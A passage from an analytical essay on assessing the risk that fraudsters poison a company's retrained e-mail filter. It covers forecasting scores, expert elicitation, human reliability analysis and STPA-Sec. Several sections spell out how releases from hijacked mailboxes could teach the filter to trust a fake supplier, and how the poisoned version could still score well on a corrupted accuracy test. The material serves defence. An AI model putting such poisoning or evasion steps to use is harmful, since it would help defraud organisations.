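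Nobody has yet shown that the method improves assessments. Murphy and Matthews say it needs to be tested empirically in a range of organisations, including to see whether it reduces incidents. They argue that decomposition improves accuracy and cite a 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues on a geopolitical forecasting tournament. But that paper tested training, teamwork and the grouping of top forecasters, so it offers little support for a checklist of organisational facts.

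### How analysts perceive risk

Even a checkable fact has to reach the assessor through somebody, and often through a screen. M'manga, Faily and colleagues (2017), in *System Design Considerations for Risk Perception*, built a model of how security analysts come to see something as a risk. They started from the research literature and checked the model against seven interviews with analysts at two organisations. It has three parts:

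- The system, including how much it automates and how clearly its interface presents events.
- The user, including their mental model of how the system works, their mental shortcuts and their biases.
- The context, including outside intelligence, the working environment, and whether the analyst can compare several sources and see the current state of the network.

The wording of a display can matter as much as its content. An analyst may react differently to a report that 40 per cent of traffic is malicious than to one that 60 per cent is harmless, although the two mean the same thing. Mental shortcuts can also mislead analysts. Some treat Internet Relay Chat, an old messaging system, as a sign of an attack because hackers like to use it.

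M'manga and colleagues illustrate the model with a fictional analyst, Sally, who notices a surge of midday traffic to her managing director's computer. The director is usually at lunch then, his secretary is on Facebook, as she normally is when he is out, and the traffic comes from an unfamiliar address. Everything Sally knows suggests an attack. Before cutting the connection, she calls the secretary, who says he is in a video conference with new partners in New York.

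The same could happen in reverse with the filter. The week looks fine if the analyst's screen shows that 98 per cent of releases were correct, but it looks like fraud if the screen shows that three accounts released forty messages from one new supplier. The model contains no numbers, and only one analyst reviewed the scenario, so assessors cannot use the model to decide how far to adjust a rating. It is still a reason for them to look at the analyst's screen as well as the incident log.

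### Scoring a forecast

The company cannot learn from its logs whether fraudsters will attempt an attack next year, so the assessor has to make a forecast. A numerical forecast is easier to test than a verbal one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly figures do not change, its makers know that they have to review it.

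The Brier score is a common way to grade probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

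Suppose that every Monday for 20 weeks the analyst forecasts a 5 per cent chance that a phishing message will get past the filter to more than ten people that week, and it happens in four of the weeks. Each quiet week contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 and each bad week contributes 0.95² = 0.9025, so the score is (16 × 0.0025 + 4 × 0.9025) / 20 = 0.1825. A forecast of 20 per cent every week would have scored (16 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 20 = 0.16.

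The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the gap between 5 and 20 per cent, and it measures the penalty for poor calibration. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true probability had been 5 per cent and the weeks independent, four or more bad weeks would have occurred only about 1.6 per cent of the time.

The remaining 0.16 arises because a constant forecast does not distinguish bad weeks from good ones. If the analyst had forecast 50 per cent for eight weeks that included all four bad ones, and zero for the rest, the score would have been 0.10. An analyst can therefore improve the score both by getting the average right and by learning which weeks are dangerous.

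In their forecasting tournament, Mellers and colleagues taught some participants about cognitive biases and advised them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. This training made the forecasts better calibrated and better at separating events that happened from those that did not. The analyst could apply the advice about past events by checking how many weeks went wrong last year before making the first forecast. But the tournament offered many questions with clear answers, while an assessor who rates poisoning once a year gets hardly any feedback.

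### A Delphi panel on AI risks

Another way to reduce the influence of one person's judgement is to ask several people. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in rounds. After each round, the organisers send everybody the distribution of answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts may revise their own answers. The answers and reasons are shared without names, so the experts have less reason to defer to the most senior among them.

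*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports three such rounds, run between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round. For each AI risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. For weapons and cyberattacks, the experts on average put the probability of catastrophe at 21 per cent if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific measures, and 12 per cent if they made pragmatic efforts.

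The 95 per cent confidence interval around the panel's average of 21 per cent runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, but it describes only the uncertainty about that average. Individual experts disagreed sharply about the probability of a catastrophe. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study that uses a rival method, criticises Delphi for forcing experts to agree. That criticism does not fit this panel well, because Saeri and colleagues published the spread of the severity estimates and set no consensus threshold for them.

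More seriously, nobody knows how well these experts forecast. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. The category also combines malware with biological and autonomous weapons, so the company can learn little about its filter from the 21 per cent figure.

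### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi method in which experts talk to each other. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the evidence alone and gives a first estimate. In the full version this has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the first two.
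2. Discuss. The experts look at each other's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator. They share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, but do not have to agree.
3. Estimate. Each expert gives a second estimate in private.
4. Aggregate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

An engineer might put the yearly chance of poisoning at 3 per cent, with 80 per cent confidence that it lies between 1 and 10 per cent. In the discussion, the engineer and the analyst could discover that the engineer meant a break-in at the training server, while the analyst meant releases from hijacked mailboxes. Their second estimates would then at least concern the same attack.

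Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used the protocol to study criminals who write malware with the help of a language model. They told experts that a cybercrime group without such help succeeds 25 per cent of the time, a figure from professional forecasters. They then presented five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if this was the hardest task its language model could solve.

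Seven of the twenty people invited answered every question during a two-hour online workshop. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Murray and colleagues later excluded two of the seven for misunderstanding the question. Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that models able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. Models have improved greatly since then, so the second range is more relevant today.

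The experts worked in two groups, and the raw estimates for the fourth task reveal what the discussion did:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the group averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is too messy for success at isolated exercises to matter much. If the organisers had assembled only one group, they would have got an estimate of either 58 or 33 per cent from experts who seemed to agree. With five people this could be chance, but it is a good reason to run two groups.

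The design may also have pushed the estimates upwards. The experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said they felt inclined to raise their answer each time.

A larger study followed in December. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the yearly damage from a type of attack into four parts:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

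The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to provide estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, a full set was 50 estimates per expert, each in four parts. The experts made their estimates twice, before and after an online workshop run by experienced forecasters. The process was so demanding that the researchers used language models in place of experts for the other eight scenarios.

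The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. These quantities are multiplied to estimate the yearly loss, so disagreements about them can compound. If one expert's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each three times another's, and their probabilities are the same, the first expert's estimate of the yearly loss is 27 times as high.

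Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some may have been consistently over- or underconfident. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for the same factor, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and note that all the experts might be far from the truth.

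### Weighting experts by their record

Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight when they combined the answers. Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed questions", which are test questions from their own field. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the model for foodborne disease, describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is unknown now but will be known later. For the filter, a seed question might be how many phishing messages employees will report next month.

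For every question, each expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values. The organisers then calculate two scores from the N seed questions.

The calibration score compares the expected shares pₖ with the shares sₖ of true answers that fell into each interval:

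D = Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ)

calibration = 1 − F(2 × N × D)

F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The result is a p-value, roughly the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentiles were accurate. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means the expert's ranges are almost certainly wrong.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each seed question, the organisers take the smallest range that covers all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, and extend it by 10 per cent on each side. If rₖ is the fraction of this range that an expert's interval k takes up, then:

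information = average over the seed questions of Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ)

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The organisers score this forecast as if it came from another expert and choose the cut-off that gives it the highest score.

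The example below has two experts and ten seed questions, with invented information scores:

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| True answers inside the 90% range | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Calibration × information | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| Weight | Over 99% | Under 1% |

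The confident expert is three times as informative but has almost no influence, because the true answer fell outside the expert's stated range six times out of ten. This is typical of the model because, as *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains, even large changes to an expert's percentiles alter the information score only modestly, whereas calibration can vary by a factor of hundreds, as it does here.

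The number and choice of seed questions therefore matter a great deal. Williams (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, notes that more questions give better estimates of both scores. The questions should also be independent. If one phishing campaign hits ten departments, asking about hijacked mailboxes in each department is much less informative than asking ten independent questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for dependent questions and notes that the weights depend on the size of the calibration scores as well as their order.

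Some evidence suggests that the scores measure expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution did better than their students on technical questions. But the paper criticises the comparisons between Cooke's weights and equal weights, because Cooke and a colleague judged the results by the same score that sets the weights, and on the same seed questions.

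Later work answers half of this criticism. For 62 elicitation studies, Eggstaff and colleagues split the seed questions in every possible way, setting the weights on one part and testing them on the other. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, a defence of Cooke's method by researchers who used it to forecast sea-level rise, presents the results as strong support for performance weights. But this test still uses the combined score that the method is designed to maximise. Such results also may not carry over to security, where attackers change their methods once they learn about the defences.

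### Calibrating on attacks that have not happened

Rare attacks produce very few outcomes for scoring expert estimates. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of a successful poisoning attack at 5 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. The company has a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without such an attack if the first is right, and a 35 per cent chance if the second is right. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the first estimate over the second.

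The Brier score can even reward complacency. After ten years with no recorded poisoning, the first assessor would score 0.0025 and the second 0.01, while a third who had called poisoning impossible would have a perfect score of 0. Targeted poisoning is also hard to detect, so the company may have missed an attack, in which case it would be scoring its assessors against a false record.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, describes the same problem on a larger scale. The catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened, and records of near misses are poor. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, estimates of the damage differ widely between sources. Experts struggle to make informed estimates without such data, and few of them know both AI and the field where the harm would occur. Good general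 forecasters might fill the gap, but it is not yet known whether they can handle such technical questions.

The workshop participants suggested some ways to test a model without data on real outcomes. One is sensitivity analysis, which means varying an uncertain input to see whether the result changes. If the company doubles its estimate of the number of fraud gangs and reviewing releases is still the best treatment, it does not need a more precise estimate. The participants also proposed checking whether the most important inputs stay the same when different experts supply the estimates. Both checks can expose a fragile model, but a model that passes them can still be wrong.

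Testing one part of the risk model against an experiment provides stronger evidence. Jackson and colleagues give the example of uplift studies, which measure how much better novice hackers do with access to an AI model. Researchers can compare the measured improvement with the experts' predictions.

The company's own proxies are hijacked mailboxes, wrongly released messages and phishing that gets past the filter. All are steps towards a poisoning attack, and they happen often enough to score forecasts every month. But someone who predicts everyday phishing well may still be poor at predicting a fraud carried out patiently. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes seed questions as closely related to the real ones, and the closest the company can get to that for poisoning is probably a planned exercise.

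Before the exercise, each engineer would give a 90 per cent range for how many planted releases it takes before a copy of the filter accepts a fake supplier, and the probability that the analyst notices the releases in the quarantine log. A colleague would then plant the releases, with management's permission, and keep them out of the live training data. If the company repeats the exercise with different senders and the true number keeps falling outside the engineers' ranges, it should put less trust in their assurance that they would notice a real attack. The exercise would improve the vulnerability rating of 4, but it could not show whether a fraud gang will try, so the threat rating of 3 would still rest on an untested opinion.

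## The case for changing the task and the organisation

Suppose the company plants fake releases as an exercise and the engineer misses every one. Managers could send the engineer on a course or lower the team's maturity score. They could also ask how long the engineer had for the check, what the screen displayed, who else should have looked, and what would have happened to an engineer who held up Monday's update.

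Researchers who start by asking about time, screens and roles take a socio-technical view, which treats people, organisation and technology as interacting parts of one system. They think most errors come from incentives, unclear roles, poor tools and heavy workloads, so an assessor should rate the working arrangement rather than the person.

Morgan Livingston, in AFCEA's *Securing Machine Learning Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, points out that a model's owner has an economic reason to leave a poisoned model alone, because fixing it means gathering and cleaning new data and then retraining, which is expensive. The e-mail filter creates a similar bad incentive on a smaller scale. A director whose invoice is quarantined will phone the engineers within the hour, but nobody phones about a poisoned release that has not yet done any harm, so even an engineer with excellent judgement would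 learn to favour letting mail through.

Zharikova and Pickl (2024), in *Human Factors in Hybrid Threat Risk Assessment*, take the opposite approach to protecting critical infrastructure. They propose training a neural network on employees' education, experience and skills, together with records of past errors, to predict new ones. They leave out budgets, culture and management support because investigators find these harder to trace in past attacks. But they write that such conditions influence the personal factors, which makes leaving them out risky. If the company always gives the Monday check to its newest engineer, and Monday has the tightest deadline, the network could attribute errors to inexperience when the deadline caused them, and the company would then hire someone more experienced instead of changing the deadline.

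### Twenty-one interviews about undefended models

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies leave their models undefended. They recruited through Upwork, a platform for freelancers, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. The advertisement did not mention security or privacy, because that would have attracted people with an interest in the subject. Participants needed at least a year's experience of building predictive models, or collecting data for them, in a company. They lived on five continents and worked on everything from sales forecasts to military intelligence.

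The interviewers first asked participants how they had trained and how they kept up with their field. They then asked about current projects, security in general and finally attacks on machine-learning systems. Before defining these attacks, they asked participants what they already knew about them. Nearly half did not know of the attacks, and only one of the 21 had implemented a defence.

Mink and colleagues describe three barriers. The first is a lack of motivation and material to learn from. Participants learned what their projects, clients and degrees required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. Some participants came across the subject by chance in a podcast or blog post, and those who tried research papers often found them hard to follow or apply.

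Participants also had no means of assessing the risk. They routinely measured accuracy, but only one had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored a model for attacks in use. One participant promised colleagues a treat if they could break a model by typing in anything they liked. This may turn up odd inputs, but it is unlikely to find a carefully optimised attack. Another participant, whose company let clients query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would need access to the company's servers to craft an evasion input. Being able to send queries can be enough, so someone with that belief would, in good faith, rate vulnerability far too low.

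The third barrier is company structure. Data scientists often did not know how colleagues had gathered the data, a data engineer did not know how the models would use it, and several participants had no contact with the security department. Most could not name anyone responsible for protecting the models. When asked whose job it was, they suggested the security staff, the web developers or the company's owner. Defence also had to compete with deadlines, budgets and accuracy. One participant put the cost of adequate expertise at millions of dollars a year, and another thought a bank would not accept any loss of accuracy.

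The e-mail filter has the same structural problem. A fake supplier could poison it even if the employees, the engineers and the analyst all did their own jobs well.

These are self-reports from a small group of freelancers, and Mink and colleagues did not try to measure how common each barrier is. The interviews also cannot show whether defences were missing for lack of support or lack of knowledge. For participants who had never heard of the attacks, ignorance alone would explain the missing defences. Mink and colleagues trace that ignorance to employers and universities, but a manager could equally take it as a reason to hire better-informed people.

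One participant, who did data science for a defence intelligence agency, is an exception. This person saw attacks "all the time", had colleagues who were experts on them, and belonged to a team that insisted on defences even when clients did not ask for them. That fits the organisational explanation, although people who care about attacks may also choose such employers.

Mink and colleagues advise companies to appoint security advocates inside machine-learning teams and to include attacks on machine-learning systems in their existing development procedures. They do not recommend particular defences, partly because new attacks keep defeating old defences.

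### The same obstacles since 2023

Later studies describe similar obstacles, although none of those below asked a new group the same questions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews five years of research on responsible AI, a broader field that includes fairness. Nearly all the papers it covers mention that this work gets less organisational support than building and releasing products. Because they were short of time, practitioners checked their systems only superficially, and some of their colleagues moved to better-funded work. Start-ups had more trouble than large technology companies, so corporate bureaucracy is not the only cause.

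*Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) reports a shortage of people who know both cybersecurity and machine learning, which leaves financial firms dependent on their vendors. The study is about defenders using AI, but protecting a model takes the same skills. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that research results often fail to reach practitioners, a complaint Mink's participants also made. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 66 per cent of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37 per cent had a process for evaluating the security of AI.

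Some evidence also supports the rival view that a person's background matters. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that security education and security work were associated with greater concern about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning was not. But they ran six such tests on this small sample, and neither security result (p-values of 0.017 and 0.035) would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Even if the link is real, an employer can provide security education.

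### An error rate for the Monday check

If working conditions cause errors, an assessor needs to know how much difference they make. Human reliability analysis, which developed largely in the nuclear power industry, estimates the probability that a person will fail at a particular task. SPAR-H is a simple version that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst starts with a base error rate and multiplies it by a number for each performance shaping factor, a condition that raises or lowers the chance of error.

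The base rate is 0.01 for diagnosis, which covers all the thinking from interpreting information to deciding to act, and 0.001 for a simple action such as pressing a button. There are eight factors:

- available time
- stress
- complexity
- experience and training
- procedures
- ergonomics, including displays and software
- fitness for duty
- work processes, which include planning, communication and management support

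*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to leave a factor at its neutral value of 1 unless they have good information about it and it clearly affects performance.

Suppose the company has adopted one of its possible treatments, and an engineer now checks each week's releases before they enter the training data. This week, three hijacked accounts have released mail from the fake supplier. The error is to let those releases through. Conditions are bad:

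- The check takes forty minutes and the engineer has exactly forty minutes. This is "barely adequate" time, with a multiplier of 10.
- A phishing wave has hit the company and directors keep calling. This is high stress, with a multiplier of 2.
- The engineer started three months ago. Less than six months counts as low experience, with a multiplier of 10.

The product is 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 2, which cannot be a probability. SPAR-H has a correction formula for such cases, in which P is the base rate and M is the product of the multipliers:

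error rate = (P × M) / (P × (M − 1) + 1)

Here that gives 2 / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67, so the engineer would miss the fake supplier about two times out of three. Rejecting a release takes a separate click, but its small error rate hardly changes the total.

With slightly more time than the check takes, say fifty minutes, the multiplier of 10 for time no longer applies and the error rate is 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.20. The method's 2005 manual requires the correction only when there are three or more adverse factors, and only two remain here. Whaley and colleagues apply it when the result would exceed 1, but using their rule would not change either figure.

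Both rules have an awkward consequence, however. If the directors stop calling but the time stays short, the product is 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1. There are only two adverse factors and the result does not exceed 1, so neither rule calls for the correction. A calm engineer would be certain to fail, while a stressed one would fail only 67 per cent of the time. Applying the formula in every case removes the contradiction:

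| Conditions for the check | Product of multipliers | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adverse factor | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Short time, high stress, low experience | 200 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Enough time, high stress, low experience | 20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Short time, normal stress, low experience | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Short time, high stress, experienced engineer | 20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

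The stress rating also needs care. Stress often results from lack of time, and Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one cause twice. If the deadline were the engineer's only worry, the analyst should probably leave stress at 1. In this example, the directors' calls justify a separate rating.

Experience is a personal factor, and in the table an experienced engineer reduces the error rate exactly as much as sufficient time does. Fitness for duty is also personal, and Whaley and colleagues include overconfidence in it, along with fatigue and illness. SPAR-H therefore does not support the idea that individual differences are unimportant. But experience here means months of relevant practice or training, which a company can check in its records and change through its rota. Giving a newcomer another ten minutes would probably cost the company even less than changing the rota.

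A second check may help less than expected if it depends on the first. If two engineers each miss the fake supplier 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it only 4 per cent of the time. If the second simply trusts the first, both miss it 20 per cent of the time. Whaley and colleagues expect such dependence when the two people know and trust each other and the second check does not use a form. They attribute dependence to a mistaken mindset that persists until new information corrects it, so it can also carry over from week to week. An engineer who accepted the supplier last Monday has a reason to accept it again. The second engineer should therefore work from a written checklist without seeing the first one's verdict.

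The exact figures deserve little trust outside a nuclear plant. Boring and Blackman (2007) wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* because the manual did not clearly explain where its numbers came from. Most of them go back to an older handbook written mainly for nuclear power plants. Whaley and colleagues expect that error rates after an incident begins will typically lie between 0.0001 and 0.1, so 0.67 is well above the usual range.

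Also, unlike with a spam filter, nobody is normally trying to cause a control-room operator's error. Suppose one Monday in ten has the bad conditions above and the rest have none. The average error rate is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.67, or about 0.08. But fraudsters who can choose which Monday to attack can expect an error rate of 0.67, and they could create the bad conditions themselves by sending the phishing wave. For deliberate attacks, the assessor should look at the worst conditions that an attacker could wait for or bring about.

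### Approving a retrained filter

To use SPAR-H, an analyst must already know which error to study. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is a way to find such errors. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for systems that learn by trial and error, explains STPA's central idea that accidents result from inadequate control of a system and not simply from a chain of broken parts. For example, every component of the filter could work as designed and the company could still pay a false invoice.

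STPA-Sec adds attackers to the analysis. *SAMD* (2026), a paper on medical devices that use AI, sets out its steps and notes that researchers have also applied it to autonomous vehicles. For the decision to put a retrained filter into service, they would look like this:

1. Losses. The company pays a false invoice, or important mail does not arrive.
2. Hazards. The filter in service accepts mail from a fraudulent sender or blocks a real one.
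3. Control actions. Employees release messages, an engineer approves the new filter, and the analyst raises an alarm.
4. Unsafe circumstances. The assessor asks when each control action could lead to a hazard.
5. Constraints. The assessor writes rules that prevent those circumstances.

The analysis needs a diagram of the control structure, which records who controls what and what feedback they get. The engineer controls which version of the filter is in service and gets feedback as an accuracy figure from a test on last week's mail. The analyst sees the quarantine and the release log but has no formal way to stop an update. Employees belong in the diagram too, because they control what the filter learns when they release mail from quarantine.

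This last point goes beyond ordinary STPA, which focuses on systems in operation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier attempts to apply the method to machine learning and proposes DeepSTPA, which extends the control loops to data collection and training. It demonstrates DeepSTPA on an automatic emergency brake. The extension matters for the filter because the problem starts with a release on Wednesday, days before anyone approves the new version.

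*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists ways in which a control action can be unsafe. It can be absent, incorrect, badly timed or out of sequence, and it can last too long or stop too soon. Most of these apply to the approval:

| Problem with the approval | Unsafe circumstance |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | The engineer approves a filter that has learned to trust the fake supplier |
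| Absent | Nobody approves a sound update during a new phishing wave, so the old filter stays in service |
| Too early | The engineer approves the filter while the analyst is still investigating suspicious releases |
| Out of sequence | The filter goes into service before anyone has tested it |
| Lasts too long | The analyst discovers the fraud, but nobody has the authority to restore last week's filter |

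The next task is to work out why each of these might happen. Carelessness is only one possible reason for an engineer to approve the poisoned filter. Three accounts have released forty messages among many thousands, so overall accuracy hardly changes. The analyst may have noticed the releases and assumed that the engineers had seen them too. Managers may judge the engineers by the number of complaints about blocked mail.

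The attacker may also have corrupted the feedback. If the test uses last week's mail with the labels that employees gave it, the fake supplier's messages count as legitimate. A sound filter loses accuracy by blocking them, so a poisoned filter that accepts them could score slightly higher. An engineer who carefully followed the accuracy figure would then be more likely to approve the poisoned filter, so training the engineer to read the figure more carefully would not help.

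From these scenarios the assessor could derive four constraints:

- The engineer tests every new version on a fixed set of messages whose labels employees cannot change.
- No version goes into service until someone has reviewed each new sender that several accounts have released.
- The analyst can put an update on hold.
- Either engineer can restore the previous version within an hour.

An auditor can check each constraint without judging anyone's personality. But the result depends on the diagram. An assessor who omitted employees as controllers would never find the poisoning route, however thoroughly they analysed the approval. STPA is also a worst-case method that does not estimate how likely any scenario is, so it cannot help the company decide whether to work first on the test set or on the power to restore old versions.

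### Linking workload to design requirements

Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026) combine human reliability analysis with STPA in *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure*. They argue that cyber risk assessments usually assume stable human performance, although an attack can change how well people work. Their framework is for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as trains or power stations.

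The analyst breaks a job into tasks and records the performance shaping factors for each one. The analyst then identifies the likely type of error, such as a slip or a misapplied rule, links it to an unsafe control action, and derives a design requirement from that link. CAIRIS, an open-source tool, stores this chain so that an engineer can trace a requirement back to a working condition.

Thron and colleagues compare normal operation with operation during a cyberattack and over a long period under attack, rather than estimating error probabilities. This avoids borrowing multipliers from the nuclear industry, but the analyst can say only that errors become more likely, not by how much.

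In Thron and colleagues' example, an operator of a safety-critical system receives many alarms at once during a suspected intrusion. Security alerts and ordinary fault alarms look alike on the screen. The operator can tell them apart in normal operation, but under attack, workload and the number of alarms rise, and over a long period fatigue makes the operator less likely to double-check. The error is mistaking the intrusion for a fault, and the unsafe control action is failing to start the incident response in time. Thron and colleagues therefore require the system to rank security-critical alerts, display them in distinct colours, make the operator acknowledge them, and escalate them.

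The example shows how to get from a human weakness to something an engineer can build. It does not show that operators would make fewer errors with the new display, and many designers would have suggested distinct colours without the framework. Compulsory acknowledgement could backfire if overloaded operators click alerts away unread. Whaley and colleagues mention control rooms where a single button acknowledged every alarm, which made operators more likely to clear an alarm before recognising it. Thron and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and plan to test it in real operations.

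For the e-mail filter, the most useful part is the comparison of operating states. An assessor could describe the Monday check in an ordinary week, in the first week of a phishing wave, and in the third week, when the engineers are tired and reports have piled up. If the forty-minute check is safe only in an ordinary week, the company could make it a rule to postpone retraining whenever there are more releases than one person can review. The old filter would miss some new phishing in the meantime, so the rule should also limit the delay.

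### Personal responsibility and comparable scores

Critics could say that this view excuses individuals, because nobody has much reason to be careful if every mistake is the fault of a deadline or a badly designed screen. The interviews by Mink and colleagues give this objection some support. Some participants had protected data without being asked, and one spoke of "a code of honor", while others did only what the rules required. None of them had much institutional encouragement to do more, so the difference probably came at least partly from the people themselves.

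But the same interviews suggest that vague responsibility excuses people more than any theory of error does. When nobody owned the task, participants could honestly say it was somebody else's. STPA-Sec assigns every control action to a named role. Once the rules make the engineer responsible for reviewing new senders, and the engineer has the time and information to do so, a manager can fairly hold the engineer to account for approving a filter without doing that review. But blaming an engineer for trusting a corrupted accuracy figure will mostly discourage other engineers from reporting mistakes.

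The complaint that socio-technical methods yield no comparable score is harder to answer. Despite its faults, AI_TAF gives each risk a level that managers can compare across systems. STPA-Sec gives a list of constraints, and a system that meets nine out of ten is not necessarily safer than one that meets six, because the one it fails to meet may be the review of new senders. SPAR-H does produce a number, but that number is the probability of a single human error. To turn it into a risk, the assessor still has to estimate how often fraudsters will try and how much a successful attempt would cost.

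The company could get a more useful number by measuring its own error rate. It could repeat the planted-release exercise in twenty weekly batches, allowing the usual forty minutes for the check in ten of them and fifty minutes in the others. If the SPAR-H estimates were right for a stressed newcomer, the engineer would miss the planted releases in about seven of the short checks and two of the long ones. A gap that large would be visible even in a trial this small, and if it did not appear, the company would have good reason to drop the nuclear multipliers. The company should randomise the order of the short and long checks so that the engineer's growing experience does not distort the comparison.

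## The case for assessing exposure and attack cost first

How often an engineer misses planted releases matters only if fraudsters can get releases into the training data. If the company trained its filter only on messages the two engineers had labelled themselves, fraudsters could not use three hijacked mailboxes to poison it, however inattentive the analyst was.

Some security researchers want assessors to find out first whether an attacker can reach the model, what the attack would cost, and whether the attacker could get the same money more easily another way. On this view, profiles of attackers and defenders add little until the assessor has those answers.

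### What real attackers do

Academic work on evasion relies heavily on gradients. A gradient shows how to change each part of an input to increase the model's error, and computing it exactly requires the model's internal parameters. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that criminals rarely use this method.

They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They also did the study of evasive phishing pages that the NIST taxonomy cites. The most common trick among the 100 evasive pages, with 25 cases, was to change the style of the company's name, and phishers have used such methods for decades.

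This evidence is incomplete because it covers only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The detector would have confidently classified a perfectly optimised page as harmless, so the sample would have excluded it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove how anyone made a given page, but think it sensible to assume that attackers choose low-effort methods that work.

Real systems also run other checks before an input reaches the model. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automation, fake or stolen accounts, and abnormal activity before a classifier examines the content. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer blocked them.

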